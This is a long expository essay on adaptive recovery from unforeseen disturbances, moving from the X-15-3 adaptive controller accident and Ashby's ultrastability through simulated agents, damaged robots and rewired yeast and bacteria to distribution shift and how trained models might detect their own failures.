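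The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. The third of the three built, the X-15-3, had a self-adjusting controller, the Honeywell MH-96. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

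*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reconstructs the MH-96's simple control rule from published descriptions. The controller raised the gains of its pitch, roll and yaw loops until it detected oscillation at frequencies where instability was likely, then lowered them. In Ashby's terms, the onset of oscillation acted as a critical state, though the gains changed gradually instead of in jumps. The controller could change how strongly it responded on each axis, but it had no setting for a reversed control surface. It flew very successfully before the accident, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two fixed-gain aircraft.

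Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the nose drifted slowly to the right. Ground control kept telling Adams that he looked good. He reported a spin at 10:34:01. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which drove the control surfaces back and forth through their full travel at maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

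Researchers agree that the limit cycle occurred but disagree about how much of the accident the controller explains. Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft then drifted about 15 degrees in heading, entered a spin and developed a limit cycle. They concluded that the MH-96 could not adapt enough to recover from the original fault. On this account, the controller's limited adjustment contributed to the accident from the start.

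Barshi and colleagues argue that the accident began with problems outside the MH-96. In their account, nobody had required environmental tests of the experimental equipment, and neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to the danger. One of his main instruments had two modes, and he probably mistook one for the other. The MH-96 mattered most at the end, when loads from its limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. It was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging it when he took manual control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also traces the loss to several interacting failures in the electrical supply, flight controls and instruments.

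The NASA account has better evidence for the early stages because it draws on telemetry and reconstructed flight data, while Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript and chose the 80 per cent loss themselves. Their simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre and the recovery from the spin, but it does show that a sudden loss of control effectiveness on one side could have been enough to defeat the MH-96. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same three researchers wrote more cautiously of how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

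Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller and gave it the same simulated fault. The simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They inferred that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, which goes far beyond what they tested. Their equations include a term for lost control effectiveness and the known limits of the actuators, so they had designed the controller for this class of fault. The simulation also did not include a pilot misreading an instrument.

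## Simulated agents, robots and cells facing conditions absent from their design or history

A direct test of Ashby's claim requires a disturbance that played no part in designing, evolving or training the system. Dydek and colleagues' simulated fault does not meet this requirement. The test also needs a comparison case, because some systems recover without a second feedback loop.

### Light-seeking agents with swapped eyes

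Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) came close to such a test. It simulated robots that steer towards a series of lights under the control of a small neural network. Each neuron has a permitted range of activity, and its connections change strength only when its activity is outside that range. The neurons' activity levels are therefore the essential variables, and the connections serve as step-mechanisms, although they change gradually.

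A genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies and mutates the best performers, produced the robots. According to Di Paolo's later lectures, it selected them only for seeking lights with normal vision and for staying internally stable. He then swapped their left and right sensors. The robots could no longer find the lights, and in most cases this drove neurons out of range, so their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots sought lights again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

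The robots did not encounter the swap during their evolution. The early period of failure serves as a comparison because it shows that the original connections could not cope with the swap.

The robots' return to the lights is harder to explain. The rule for changing connections depends only on neural activity, so the changes could have stopped at a pattern that left a robot circling in the dark. Suppose that, with swapped sensors, 5 per cent of connection patterns keep the neurons in range and take the robot to the light, while another 15 per cent keep them in range but do nothing useful. A blind search that stops at the first in-range pattern would find one that takes the robot to the light only one time in four.

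Evolution can improve these odds. It selected the same robots for both light-seeking and neural stability, which favoured networks whose neurons stay in range while the robot approaches a light. If the neurons also leave their range whenever the robot does something else, the connections can settle only when the robot approaches lights again. But selection under normal vision did not require the neurons to leave their range at those times, because a successful robot spends little time doing anything but approaching lights. Di Paolo's "in most cases" suggests that some robots lost the light while their neurons stayed in range. Such a robot, like the girl at the stove, has nothing to start a search.

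### When balanced neurons restore a rhythm

This problem is easier to study in small circuits, as Izquierdo, Aguilera and Beer did in *Analysis of Ultrastability in Small Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). In *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties* (2025), Stolting and Beer derived conditions under which regulating average activity restores a circuit's behavior.

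They modelled a circuit in crustaceans that produces bursts of activity in three phases. They optimised 100 networks to burst in the right order, then let two parameters of each network adjust themselves according to the average activity of the corresponding neurons. An average contains no information about order. If three neurons each fire for a third of the cycle, their averages are the same whether they fire in the order 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2.

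A graph with the two adjustable parameters as its axes shows the result. One neuron's average activity is on target along one curve, and the other's along a second curve. The parameters drift to a point where the curves meet. If that point lies in the region where the bursts come in the right order, the rhythm returns. Otherwise the circuit settles with both averages on target but the wrong rhythm. In some circuits the outcome depends on the disturbance.

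Stolting and Beer ran ten optimisations of the target ranges and averaging times for each network, aiming for recovery from changes to those two parameters, so their experiment does not test an unforeseen disturbance. It does show what a designer has to arrange when the sensors measure something other than the function that matters. Even after optimisation, the mechanisms varied in how well they restored the rhythm.

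### Agents that met the swap during evolution

In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), Santos, Husbands and Froese repeated Di Paolo's experiment, except that their agents experienced swapped sensors during evolution as well as during their own lives.

Each agent had three neurons and lived for 15,000 simulated seconds, and its sensors changed over every 250 seconds. With normal vision, it scored well by reaching lights and keeping its neurons in range. To score well with swapped vision, it had to fail at both in the first half of its life and succeed at both in the second. Evolution therefore selected directly for the ability to adapt to this disturbance, and for roughly when the adaptation should happen.

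At first, the best agent turned on the spot when its sensors were swapped. Over 10,000 repeated runs, its average light-seeking score with swapped sensors started near zero and rose almost steadily for about 10,000 seconds. The sensors were swapped for half that time, so the agent needed about 20 periods of practice, or 83 minutes in total. These runs measure how reliably one agent adapted, but not how often evolution produces an agent that can adapt.

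The agent kept its old skill while it learned the new one. Its score with normal vision stayed near the maximum throughout, and by the end one set of connections could handle both conditions. It could then switch from one behaviour to the other without any neuron leaving its range. The homeostat had once reached such a setting by chance, but it usually lost old adaptations.

The agent also improved gradually. Its behaviour got better while its neurons were still out of range but moving back into it, so the changes had a useful direction. Evolution had supplied that direction, which a homeostat's stepping switch lacks. Of the 36 numbers that evolution adjusted, nine determined the rule by which each of the network's connections changed, and nine more set how fast and which way each rule worked.

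### A homeostat on wheels

Battle's robots are closer to Ashby's machine because they draw their settings at random. Small size and sparse wiring had speeded up Battle's simulated robot, and they also guided the design of the physical version. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015), by Battle, describes this version, which has two units, one for each motor, that can affect each other only through the robot's movements.

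The robot has to keep enough light falling on its photocells and keep its motors from sticking at full power. Each unit could receive five inputs, for ten weights in all, but Battle fixed six and left four to the search. Each trial lasts three seconds. If the light or a motor is out of range, the robot draws new weights. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted 20 trials, or one minute. This is a fairly weak test, since a setting with a 5 per cent chance of failing in each trial would pass it 36 per cent of the time.

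The robot found many stable settings. Many simply made it spin on the spot, which keeps the light level constant. In another, it drove backwards round the lamp once every 6.7 seconds with the lamp on its right. Battle found that the equations for this setting had no matching steady solution with the lamp on the left, so the setting depends on where the lamp is.

Two prepared responses protected the robot during bad trials. If it hit the lamp, it reversed for a second, and if it strayed too far, it returned to a set distance. Without the second response, a poor setting could have taken it too far into the dark for any later setting to bring it back.

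Battle's experiment shows that a real robot can find a workable setting by random search, but he did not disturb the robot afterwards. In his online simulation, visitors can swap the robot's eyes after it has settled and see whether it adapts again. Counting the successes over many runs would give a test much like Di Paolo's, but without the evolved rules.

### Moving the target

An agent can also respond to trouble through allostasis, which means adjusting the targets it tries to maintain to suit expected conditions. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, compared allostasis with regulation around fixed targets in simulated societies of six agents, each of which needed food and company.

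One group had a fixed energy target of 0.7. In the second, a signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol rose when food was scarce or an agent's needs were unmet. As the signal rose, it lowered the energy target, to a minimum of 0.5. In the third, friendly contact also made agents slower to become stressed. Khan ran each group 24 times in each of three worlds: one with four items of food throughout, one where the number changed gradually between four and one, and one where it switched suddenly between four and one every 2,000 steps.

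Across all three worlds, agents with a movable energy target lived about 13 per cent longer than those with a fixed one, though the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 26 per cent. Agents that also responded to friendly contact lived about 29 per cent longer than those with fixed targets. The differences were larger where the food supply changed more.

Khan also measured how far agents were from their targets, but this comparison is harder to interpret. If an agent's energy is 0.4 and its target falls from 0.7 to 0.5, its deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.1 even though it has eaten nothing. Lifespan avoids this problem because an agent died when its energy reached zero, whatever its target was.

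The experiment supports movable targets only for a shortage that the designer expected, because Khan's cortisol-like signal was built to respond to scarce food. The signal responds to present scarcity and need and does not predict the next change in the food supply, so "anticipatory" somewhat overstates what it does. Khan acknowledges that the model also leaves out the wear and tear that constant readjustment causes in real animals.

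### Robots that lose sensors or motors

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of its body that could explain the result. It then chose a movement for which the models gave different predictions, so that the next measurement would eliminate some of them. Once it had a good model, it looked for a gait in simulation before trying it on the ground. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new way to walk.

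*Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that adapted to damage without diagnosing it. The team used simulations of the intact robot to prepare a map of about 13,000 gaits, arranged by how much each leg touched the ground. After damage, the robot tried a promising gait and used the result to update its predictions of how well similar gaits would work. If a gait that relied on the broken leg failed, the robot became less likely to try others that relied on it. The robot usually recovered in under two minutes from damage that the map had not included, such as a missing or broken leg.

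Both methods need a simulation of the robot. In *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots*, Baldini, Braccini and Roli (2025) tried a much simpler method because they hope eventually to use it in microscopic robots. They tested it on simulated robots that did not contain simulations of themselves.

Each robot had two wheels and 24 sensors, connected to a random network of 500 on/off nodes. The robot learned by moving its sensor connections to different nodes. It alternated between using the best set of connections it had found and trying a variation with up to six connections moved. If the variation scored better, it became the new best set. Unlike the homeostat, the robot kept its best setting and went on searching when nothing was wrong.

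The robot also had to keep retesting its best set, because damage can make an old score misleading. Suppose a set scored 900 before the damage and 300 after it. If the robot never retests the set, it will reject every new set that scores less than 900, and the damaged robot may be unable to score that high. If it retests the set and averages each new score with the old one, the score falls to 600, then 450, and a set that scores 500 can replace it.

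Baldini and colleagues tested 2,500 controllers with each type and severity of fault. The tasks were to drive round a square circuit without collisions and to approach a distant light. The researchers excluded robots that had not learned their task before the damage, so the results describe recovery only in robots whose random networks could perform the task.

| Fault | Avoiding collisions | Approaching the light |
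|---|---|---|
| One motor at half speed | score rose | modest recovery |
| Both motors at half speed | score declined slowly, then levelled off | slight further decline |
| Sensors disconnected | large drop, slowest recovery of the sensor faults | best recovery with about half the sensors disconnected |
| Sensors stuck at one value | large drop, faster recovery | recovery even with heavy damage |
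| Sensors sending random values | smaller drop, recovery almost to normal | largest drop, little recovery unless few sensors failed |

A robot with one slow motor scored better because of a flaw in the scoring formula. It gave a robot credit for having both motors switched on, which normally meant it was driving straight. With one motor slow, the robot curved round the circuit but still got that credit. Even with every sensor faulty, some robots avoided collisions because they had found a movement that suited this circuit. Like the homeostat's setting with the glass fibre, that solution may fail when the surroundings change.

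For comparison, other robots began with the same damage and random connections. Both groups eventually reached similar scores, but the robots that had already learned the task did better soon after the damage, especially when the fault was small. This advantage was smaller in the light-seeking task. A variation moved at most six of the 24 sensor connections, so it kept at least three-quarters of the arrangement that had worked before.

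The robots had 480 trials to recover, equivalent to 20 hours of driving round the circuit or six hours of approaching the light. Cully and colleagues' robot took two minutes, but the robots and tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

None of the faults affected the robot's ability to score itself. Baldini and colleagues put every sensor fault on the connection between the sensor and the controller, so the robot still calculated its score from correct information. They acknowledge that damage to the sensors themselves could defeat the method. The learning rule contained no list of faults, but the experimenters used only faults that left the second feedback loop intact.

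### Yeast and bacteria with rewired genes

Living cells inherit responses that evolved over a long history, so surprising them requires a problem their ancestors could not have met. Erez Braun's laboratory created one for yeast in *Synthetic Gene Recruitment Reveals Adaptive Reprogramming of Gene Regulation in Yeast* (Stolovicki, Dror and colleagues, 2006). The team put a gene that yeast needs to make histidine, an essential building block of proteins, under the control of the system for digesting galactose, which glucose strongly shuts down. They then gave the cells glucose and no histidine, so the food switched off a gene the cells needed to grow.

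The populations resumed growth within days, and later generations inherited the new state. Yeast had never faced this combination, so it is hard to explain the recovery as a specific evolved response. The laboratory later measured gene activity across the whole genome. A large share of genes had changed their activity, and many changed differently when the experiment was repeated, which looks more like a search than a fixed programme.

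Selection among cells could produce much the same result. If one cell in a thousand already makes enough of the missing enzyme, and these cells double while the others do not divide, they will make up about half the population after ten doublings, although no cell has adapted. The favoured cells need not be mutants, since genetically identical cells vary in how active each gene is, and their offspring may inherit that activity for a while. Braun's group later reported that a large fraction of individual cells adapted, which counts against rare mutants as the explanation. To exclude selection altogether, researchers have to follow single cells and see them change from not growing to growing.

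Kashiwagi and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes by Fitness-Induced Attractor Selection*, inserted into bacteria two sets of genes that repress each other, so that a cell tends to settle with one set active and the other quiet. Each set supplied something the cell needed in one of two nutrient-poor media. No signal from the medium controlled which set was active, yet most cells ended up activating the set they needed.

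Their explanation closely resembles Ashby's. A cell in the right state grows well, and its high activity keeps it in that state despite random fluctuations. A cell in the wrong state is less active, so fluctuations can more easily knock it into the other state. The cell doesn't need to detect which nutrient is missing, because growing poorly is enough to make its state less stable. However, the experimenters had built both useful states, so the bacteria only had to settle into the right one, a far easier task than the yeast's.

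Schreier, Soen and Brenner (2017), in *Exploratory Adaptation in Large Random Networks*, examined whether such a search could work with thousands of genes. They simulated random networks in which the strengths of the connections drifted at random as long as one overall output was off target. Many networks found a stable state with the right output if they had hubs, a few nodes that influenced very many others, but networks without hubs rarely did. In Ashby's most pessimistic calculation, every variable had to become stable independently, whereas here the variables could settle together and only one combined output had to reach a particular value. The simulation shows that this kind of search is possible in a large network, but not that yeast uses it.

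A later experiment supports the idea that a search takes place within cells. In *Stochastic Tuning of Gene Expression Enables Cellular Adaptation in the Absence of Pre-existing Regulatory Circuitry* (2018), Freddolino, Yang and colleagues put a gene that yeast needs to make uracil under the control of an artificial DNA sequence with no link to the uracil supply. When the cells had to make their own uracil, they gradually increased the gene's activity. They propose that the activity varies at random and that a cell reinforces changes that are followed by better health. If this is right, the cells do more than Ashby's machine, because they use an improvement to guide the next change instead of waiting for a setting that works outright.

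### Crossed nerves that stayed crossed

Marina crossed a monkey's eye muscles, and Sperry crossed the nerves in a spider monkey's arm. These injuries were new to the animals and their ancestors, yet both animals recovered, and Ashby took their recoveries as evidence of ultrastability.

Sperry's other animals, by contrast, did not adapt. In the early 1940s he crossed nerves or transposed muscles in the hind legs of rats, so that the foot moved down when it should have moved up. The rats never corrected the movement. He also rotated the eyes of amphibians, and these animals kept lunging in the wrong direction for food, even though every lunge missed and they had plenty of time to adjust.

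These failures are hard to reconcile with Ashby's claim that an organism must be ultrastable. He could answer that the connections involved were fixed by inheritance and contained no step-mechanisms, or that missing a fly does not push the relevant quantity past a critical state. Either is possible, but unless someone identifies the adjustable connections and the critical states before the operation, ultrastability can be made to fit both the monkey that recovered and the rat that did not.

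The spider monkey's gradual recovery does not clearly favour Ashby's mechanism either. The animal could see where its hand was going, so it could have used the direction of each error to correct its movements. A monkey also has a large cerebral cortex and can hold a limb back while it works out a new movement. Sperry's results are stronger evidence for differences in the ability to readjust between species and parts of the nervous system than for a single principle governing them all.

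### What guided each search

A search is blind if it has no information about which untested setting is more likely to work. A model can provide this information by predicting the result of a trial. Past selection can provide it by filling the repertoire with good candidates or by shaping the rule for choosing the next one. If one setting in 1,000 works, a model that correctly rules out 99 per cent of the settings cuts the average random search from 1,000 trials to ten.

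| System | Was the disturbance absent beforehand? | What narrowed the search |
|---|---|---|
| Di Paolo's agents | yes | evolved rules of change and neural ranges |
| Santos and colleagues' agents | no, evolution included it | rules evolved for this disturbance |
| Battle's robot | no disturbance after it settled | six weights fixed by the designer |
| Khan's agents | no, the designer expected shortages | a prepared rule for moving targets |
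| Bongard and colleagues' robot | yes, for the particular injury | a model of its own body |
| Cully and colleagues' robot | yes | a map of gaits made before the damage |
| Baldini and colleagues' robots | yes, for the learning rule | the best connections found so far |
| Braun's yeast | yes | uncertain, with some selection among cells possible |
| Kashiwagi and colleagues' bacteria | yes, for the missing signal | two useful states built in by the experimenters |

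The robots that recovered fastest relied on extensive work done beforehand. Cully and colleagues' robot needed only a short search because a computer had already tried millions of gaits in simulation. Its designers did not foresee each injury, but they knew that a robot with a damaged leg could probably still walk with one of an intact robot's gaits. The resulting map of gaits would have been little help with an injury that made all of them useless.

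An experimenter has to remove the preparation to measure how much it contributed. Baldini and colleagues' robots with random starting connections provide such a test. They eventually succeeded, which shows that earlier learning saved time but was not essential. The corresponding test for Di Paolo's agents would keep the evolved connections and replace the evolved rules of change with random ones. Blind search would explain the agents' recovery if they still returned to the light about as often, whereas evolution would explain most of it if they settled down in the dark.

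## Distribution shift: how a trained model could notice that it is failing

The robots that recovered from damage could measure how well each new gait or connection worked. A machine-learning model that reads X-rays or sorts loan applications usually gets no feedback on whether its answers are right. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answer to each input, until the answers fit a set of examples. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

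Classical learning theory assumes that the model will face new examples from the same distribution as its training data (*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, 2026). A distribution shift breaks that assumption.

### The main kinds of shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines a shift as any change in the joint probability of the input X and the correct answer Y. There are three main kinds:

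- **Changed inputs**, or covariate shift. Some inputs become commoner or rarer, but each input has the same chance of each answer as before.
- **Changed class frequencies**, or label shift. Some answers become commoner or rarer, but each class still produces the same mix of inputs.
- **Changed relation of input to answer**, or concept shift. The same input now calls for a different answer, or for the old answer less often.

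Suppose a model diagnoses an illness from a single test. In the training data, 20 per cent of patients test positive. Of these, 80 per cent are ill, compared with 5 per cent of those who test negative. The model therefore outputs "ill" with 80 per cent confidence after a positive test, and "healthy" with 95 per cent confidence after a negative one.

| Conditions | Positive tests | Average confidence | Accuracy |
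|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 92% | 92% |
| Positive tests become commoner, but mean the same | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| Illness rises from 20% to 60% of patients | 50% | 87.5% | 86% |
| A new strain escapes the test, so 30% of negatives are ill | 20% | 92% | 72% |

With the new strain, accuracy falls by 20 points, but the model's confidence and the share of positive tests do not change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Changed inputs can also be worse than the table suggests. Both test results in this example appeared in the training data, but a model given an input unlike anything in its training data may have no good basis for its confidence.

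In Ashby's terms, the new strain changes a parameter of the environment. The weights are parameters too, and while they are fixed, the model has only one field in any given environment, and nothing replaces that field if it is bad. The comparison fits a robot's controller better than a model that only labels X-rays, which has no primary feedback loop because its diagnosis does not alter the next patient's X-ray. To become ultrastable, either kind of model would need a quantity that leaves its limits when the answers go wrong and a way of changing the model in response.

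### Widening what is foreseen

A designer can postpone the need for both additions by training one model to cope with many conditions. In domain randomisation, the training program randomly sets conditions such as the robot's mass, the friction of the floor or the noise in its sensors at the start of each simulated episode. The robot learns a single way of behaving that does well on average across these conditions. This resembles robust control, except that the designer relies on results from sampled conditions and has no proof that the behaviour will work across the whole range.

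According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomisation can help when the real system falls within or near the variations used in training, but it guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the robot will be able to perform if the real conditions lie within the randomised set. This is too strong, because a robot that performs well on average across the set can still fail in a few of the conditions.

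Training under randomised conditions can greatly improve performance within the range of those conditions. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced an inverted pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor delays varied by up to 10 per cent. Training with these variations raised the average reward over 1,000 episodes from 440 to 643. The bicycle robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) needed randomisation to work. A controller trained without it survived about as often in simulation as one trained with it, but the real robot vibrated strongly and fell at once. The simulated test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it also left out the variations.

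Performance outside the training range is harder to predict. The vision model in *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) was trained with cameras up to 2 metres from the centre line. Its score, which measures how much its predictions overlap with the truth, was still 0.88 at 2.5 metres but only 0.48 at 3 metres. Errors in the camera's assumed position and angle did much less harm, lowering the score only from 0.91 to 0.87 at four times the training level. A designer who had tested only those errors, or had stopped at 2.5 metres, would have had no warning of the sharp drop at 3 metres.

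Widening the range too far also worsens performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a humanoid robot. The robot's average error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. A robot trained for very different bodies and floors tends to move cautiously in every case.

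Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for the worst case instead of the average one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, where loss is a measure of how bad an answer is. The robust method considers every distribution within a distance r of the training data, and minimises the average loss under the worst of them. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived a limit on how much worse the resulting model can do than the best model for the new environment:

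extra loss ≤ L × (distance from the prepared set to the new distribution) + penalty(r) + remainder

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The penalty grows with r, and the remainder does not depend on r. Suppose the real shift has size 5. Ordinary training leaves the full distance of 5 uncovered, and a set with r = 3 leaves 2. A set with r = 5 leaves nothing uncovered, but its penalty is larger.

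To choose r well, the designer needs some idea of how large the shift will be. Li, Mao and colleagues also analysed a method that sets a tolerable loss and then limits how fast the loss can grow with distance. This method can do better when the designer knows the direction of the shift but badly underestimates its size. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift. A popular version of worst-case training gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) points out that this cannot supply information about regions that the training data never cover.

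Worst-case training methods can bring only small gains, even for groups that are in the data. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), an ordinary neural network scored 72.1 on average and 44.7 on its worst group across five tabular datasets. The best of three worst-case methods raised the worst-group score to 47.8 but lowered the average to 70.0. Another did worse than ordinary training on both measures.

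### Candidates for the essential variable

However broad its training, a model may meet a shift that the training did not cover, and it then needs a signal that something is wrong. The most direct signal would be whether its answers are correct, but usually nobody can observe that in time. Any monitor therefore has to use a substitute, which can miss danger just as an animal's tongue misses a tasteless poison.

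The easiest substitute is the model's own uncertainty. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 become about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is too low. It misses errors the model makes with high confidence, which happen easily because the probabilities cover only the answers the model was trained to give. A classifier of cats and dogs has to split the probability between "cat" and "dog" even if the picture shows an aeroplane.

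In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image classifiers with detectors for unfamiliar inputs, set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 per cent of images from unfamiliar classes passed too. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, over 90 per cent of examples from two other datasets went undetected. One of those datasets poses the same kind of question as the training data, so the model may often have been right about it. A detector can be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs but bad at spotting wrong answers, or the reverse.

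A monitor can instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. It usually uses the model's internal features, which are the values in its second-to-last layer. The designer records each class's average features and how they normally vary, and the monitor calculates the new input's distance from the nearest class. This method fails if the model has not learned the features that would set the new input apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

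The usual measure for such signals is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.537 on the dogs. Larger models learn more features, but even the largest model tested had more than 5 per cent error that no method based on its features could remove.

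Designers have tried to repair both signals by showing the model examples of "anything else" during training. This works when the unfamiliar inputs it meets later resemble those examples. In one test by Li, Lu and colleagues, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. A designer who chooses such examples is still listing disturbances in advance.

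A change in input statistics shows up in a batch of inputs, even if no single input looks odd. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on one feature at a time. For each value, the test compares the fraction of old readings at or below it with the fraction of new readings at or below it, then finds the largest gap. It raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With 20 independent features, at least one would give a false alarm about 64 per cent of the time, unless the designer sets a stricter threshold.

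Such a monitor would have detected the rise in positive tests in the diagnostic example, but not the new strain. Testing features separately can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose two sensors each read high half the time and have always given the same reading. If their readings begin to differ, each sensor still reads high half the time, and neither test detects the change.

Correct answers may arrive later, for example from biopsies, and the monitor can then calculate the model's recent accuracy. It does not need many answers, because the diagnostic model would get about 23 of 25 patients right before the new strain and 18 afterwards. But if results take three months and the clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, the new strain will cause about 600 extra wrong diagnoses before the first result arrives. Some answers never arrive. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay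 their loans, but not whether rejected ones would have.

For an agent, a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, the monitor can use task reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reward comes closest to Ashby's essential variables because it can respond to anything that affects the result, but it often arrives only at the end. The benchmark used in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) grades whole conversations, not single turns, so the reward alone doesn't show where a conversation went wrong. Reward is also misleading when it measures the wrong thing, as with the simulated robot whose score rose after one of its motors slowed down.

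### Two worlds with the same inputs

Better engineering can improve the first three signals, but it cannot make them reliable for every shift. Suppose there are only two inputs, A and B, each occurring half the time. A model answers "yes" to A and "no" to B.

| | Right answer to A | Right answer to B | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | yes | no | 100% |
| World 2 | no | yes | 0% |

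The inputs are the same in both worlds, and so are the model's answers, confidence and internal features. A monitor that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate in both. An estimate of 100 per cent is right in the first world and wrong by 100 points in the second. The safest estimate is 50 per cent, which is wrong by 50 points in either.

Suppose someone knows perfectly how inputs and answers were distributed before a shift, and how inputs are distributed after it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, they can work out a model's new accuracy if and only if that knowledge leaves just one possible relation between inputs and answers after the shift. Working out the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the new conditions.

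No single method therefore works for every kind of shift, even if the new conditions come from a short list. Suppose the clinic in the diagnostic example notices that the share of positive tests has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. If each result still implies the same probability of illness as before, the model's accuracy is now 87.5 per cent. If illness has become more common instead, it is 86 per cent. The gap is small here, but the clinic cannot tell from the test results which figure is right. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) likewise treats the two kinds of shift as impossible to tell apart from such data alone.

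This limits Ashby's argument about the glass fibre, which requires the essential variables to respond to every condition in force. Confidence, feature distance and input statistics do not meet that requirement, because the relation between inputs and correct answers can change without affecting any of them. A machine that searched for new settings until these signals returned to normal could stop at a setting that gave wrong answers. Checking a single answer would distinguish the two worlds above, so even a few correct answers can help more than a large improvement in the other signals.

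### Estimating accuracy without answers

Many shifts are milder than a complete reversal, and a model's accuracy can then be estimated quite well without labelled answers. Garg and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this. Suppose a model gets 92 per cent of its labelled test examples right. The designer finds the confidence level that 92 per cent of those examples exceed. If only 80 per cent of inputs exceed that level when the model is in use, its estimated accuracy is 80 per cent. The method assumes that the share of inputs above that level will still roughly match the share the model gets right.

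*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on 197 shifts. Most were artificial corruptions of small photographs, and seven were collections of skin images from other institutions. The thresholding method was wrong by 4.4 percentage points on average, and a version with separate settings for each class was wrong by 2.9. But when the test images came only from the two classes that were rarest in training, the methods' average error was 27.0 points, and separate settings reduced it only to 21.7. An error of that size could hide the whole effect of the new strain.

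No method was best in every test in *ALSA* (2025) either. On one new collection of photographs, one version of the study's own method had an error of 0.6 points, against 4.6 for the thresholding method. On corrupted photographs from the same source, the thresholding method had an error of 2.3 points, against 4.2 and 5.1 for the two versions of the study's method. The designer would have to know the kind of shift to choose between them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that detectors outside image analysis lack standard baselines, and that their results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose.

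### Language models and agents

A language model's uncertainty can also help identify wrong answers. On general-knowledge questions, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.73 for one model and 0.76 for another, using the best uncertainty signal for each. AUROC here is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. All the signals were weak on school mathematics problems.

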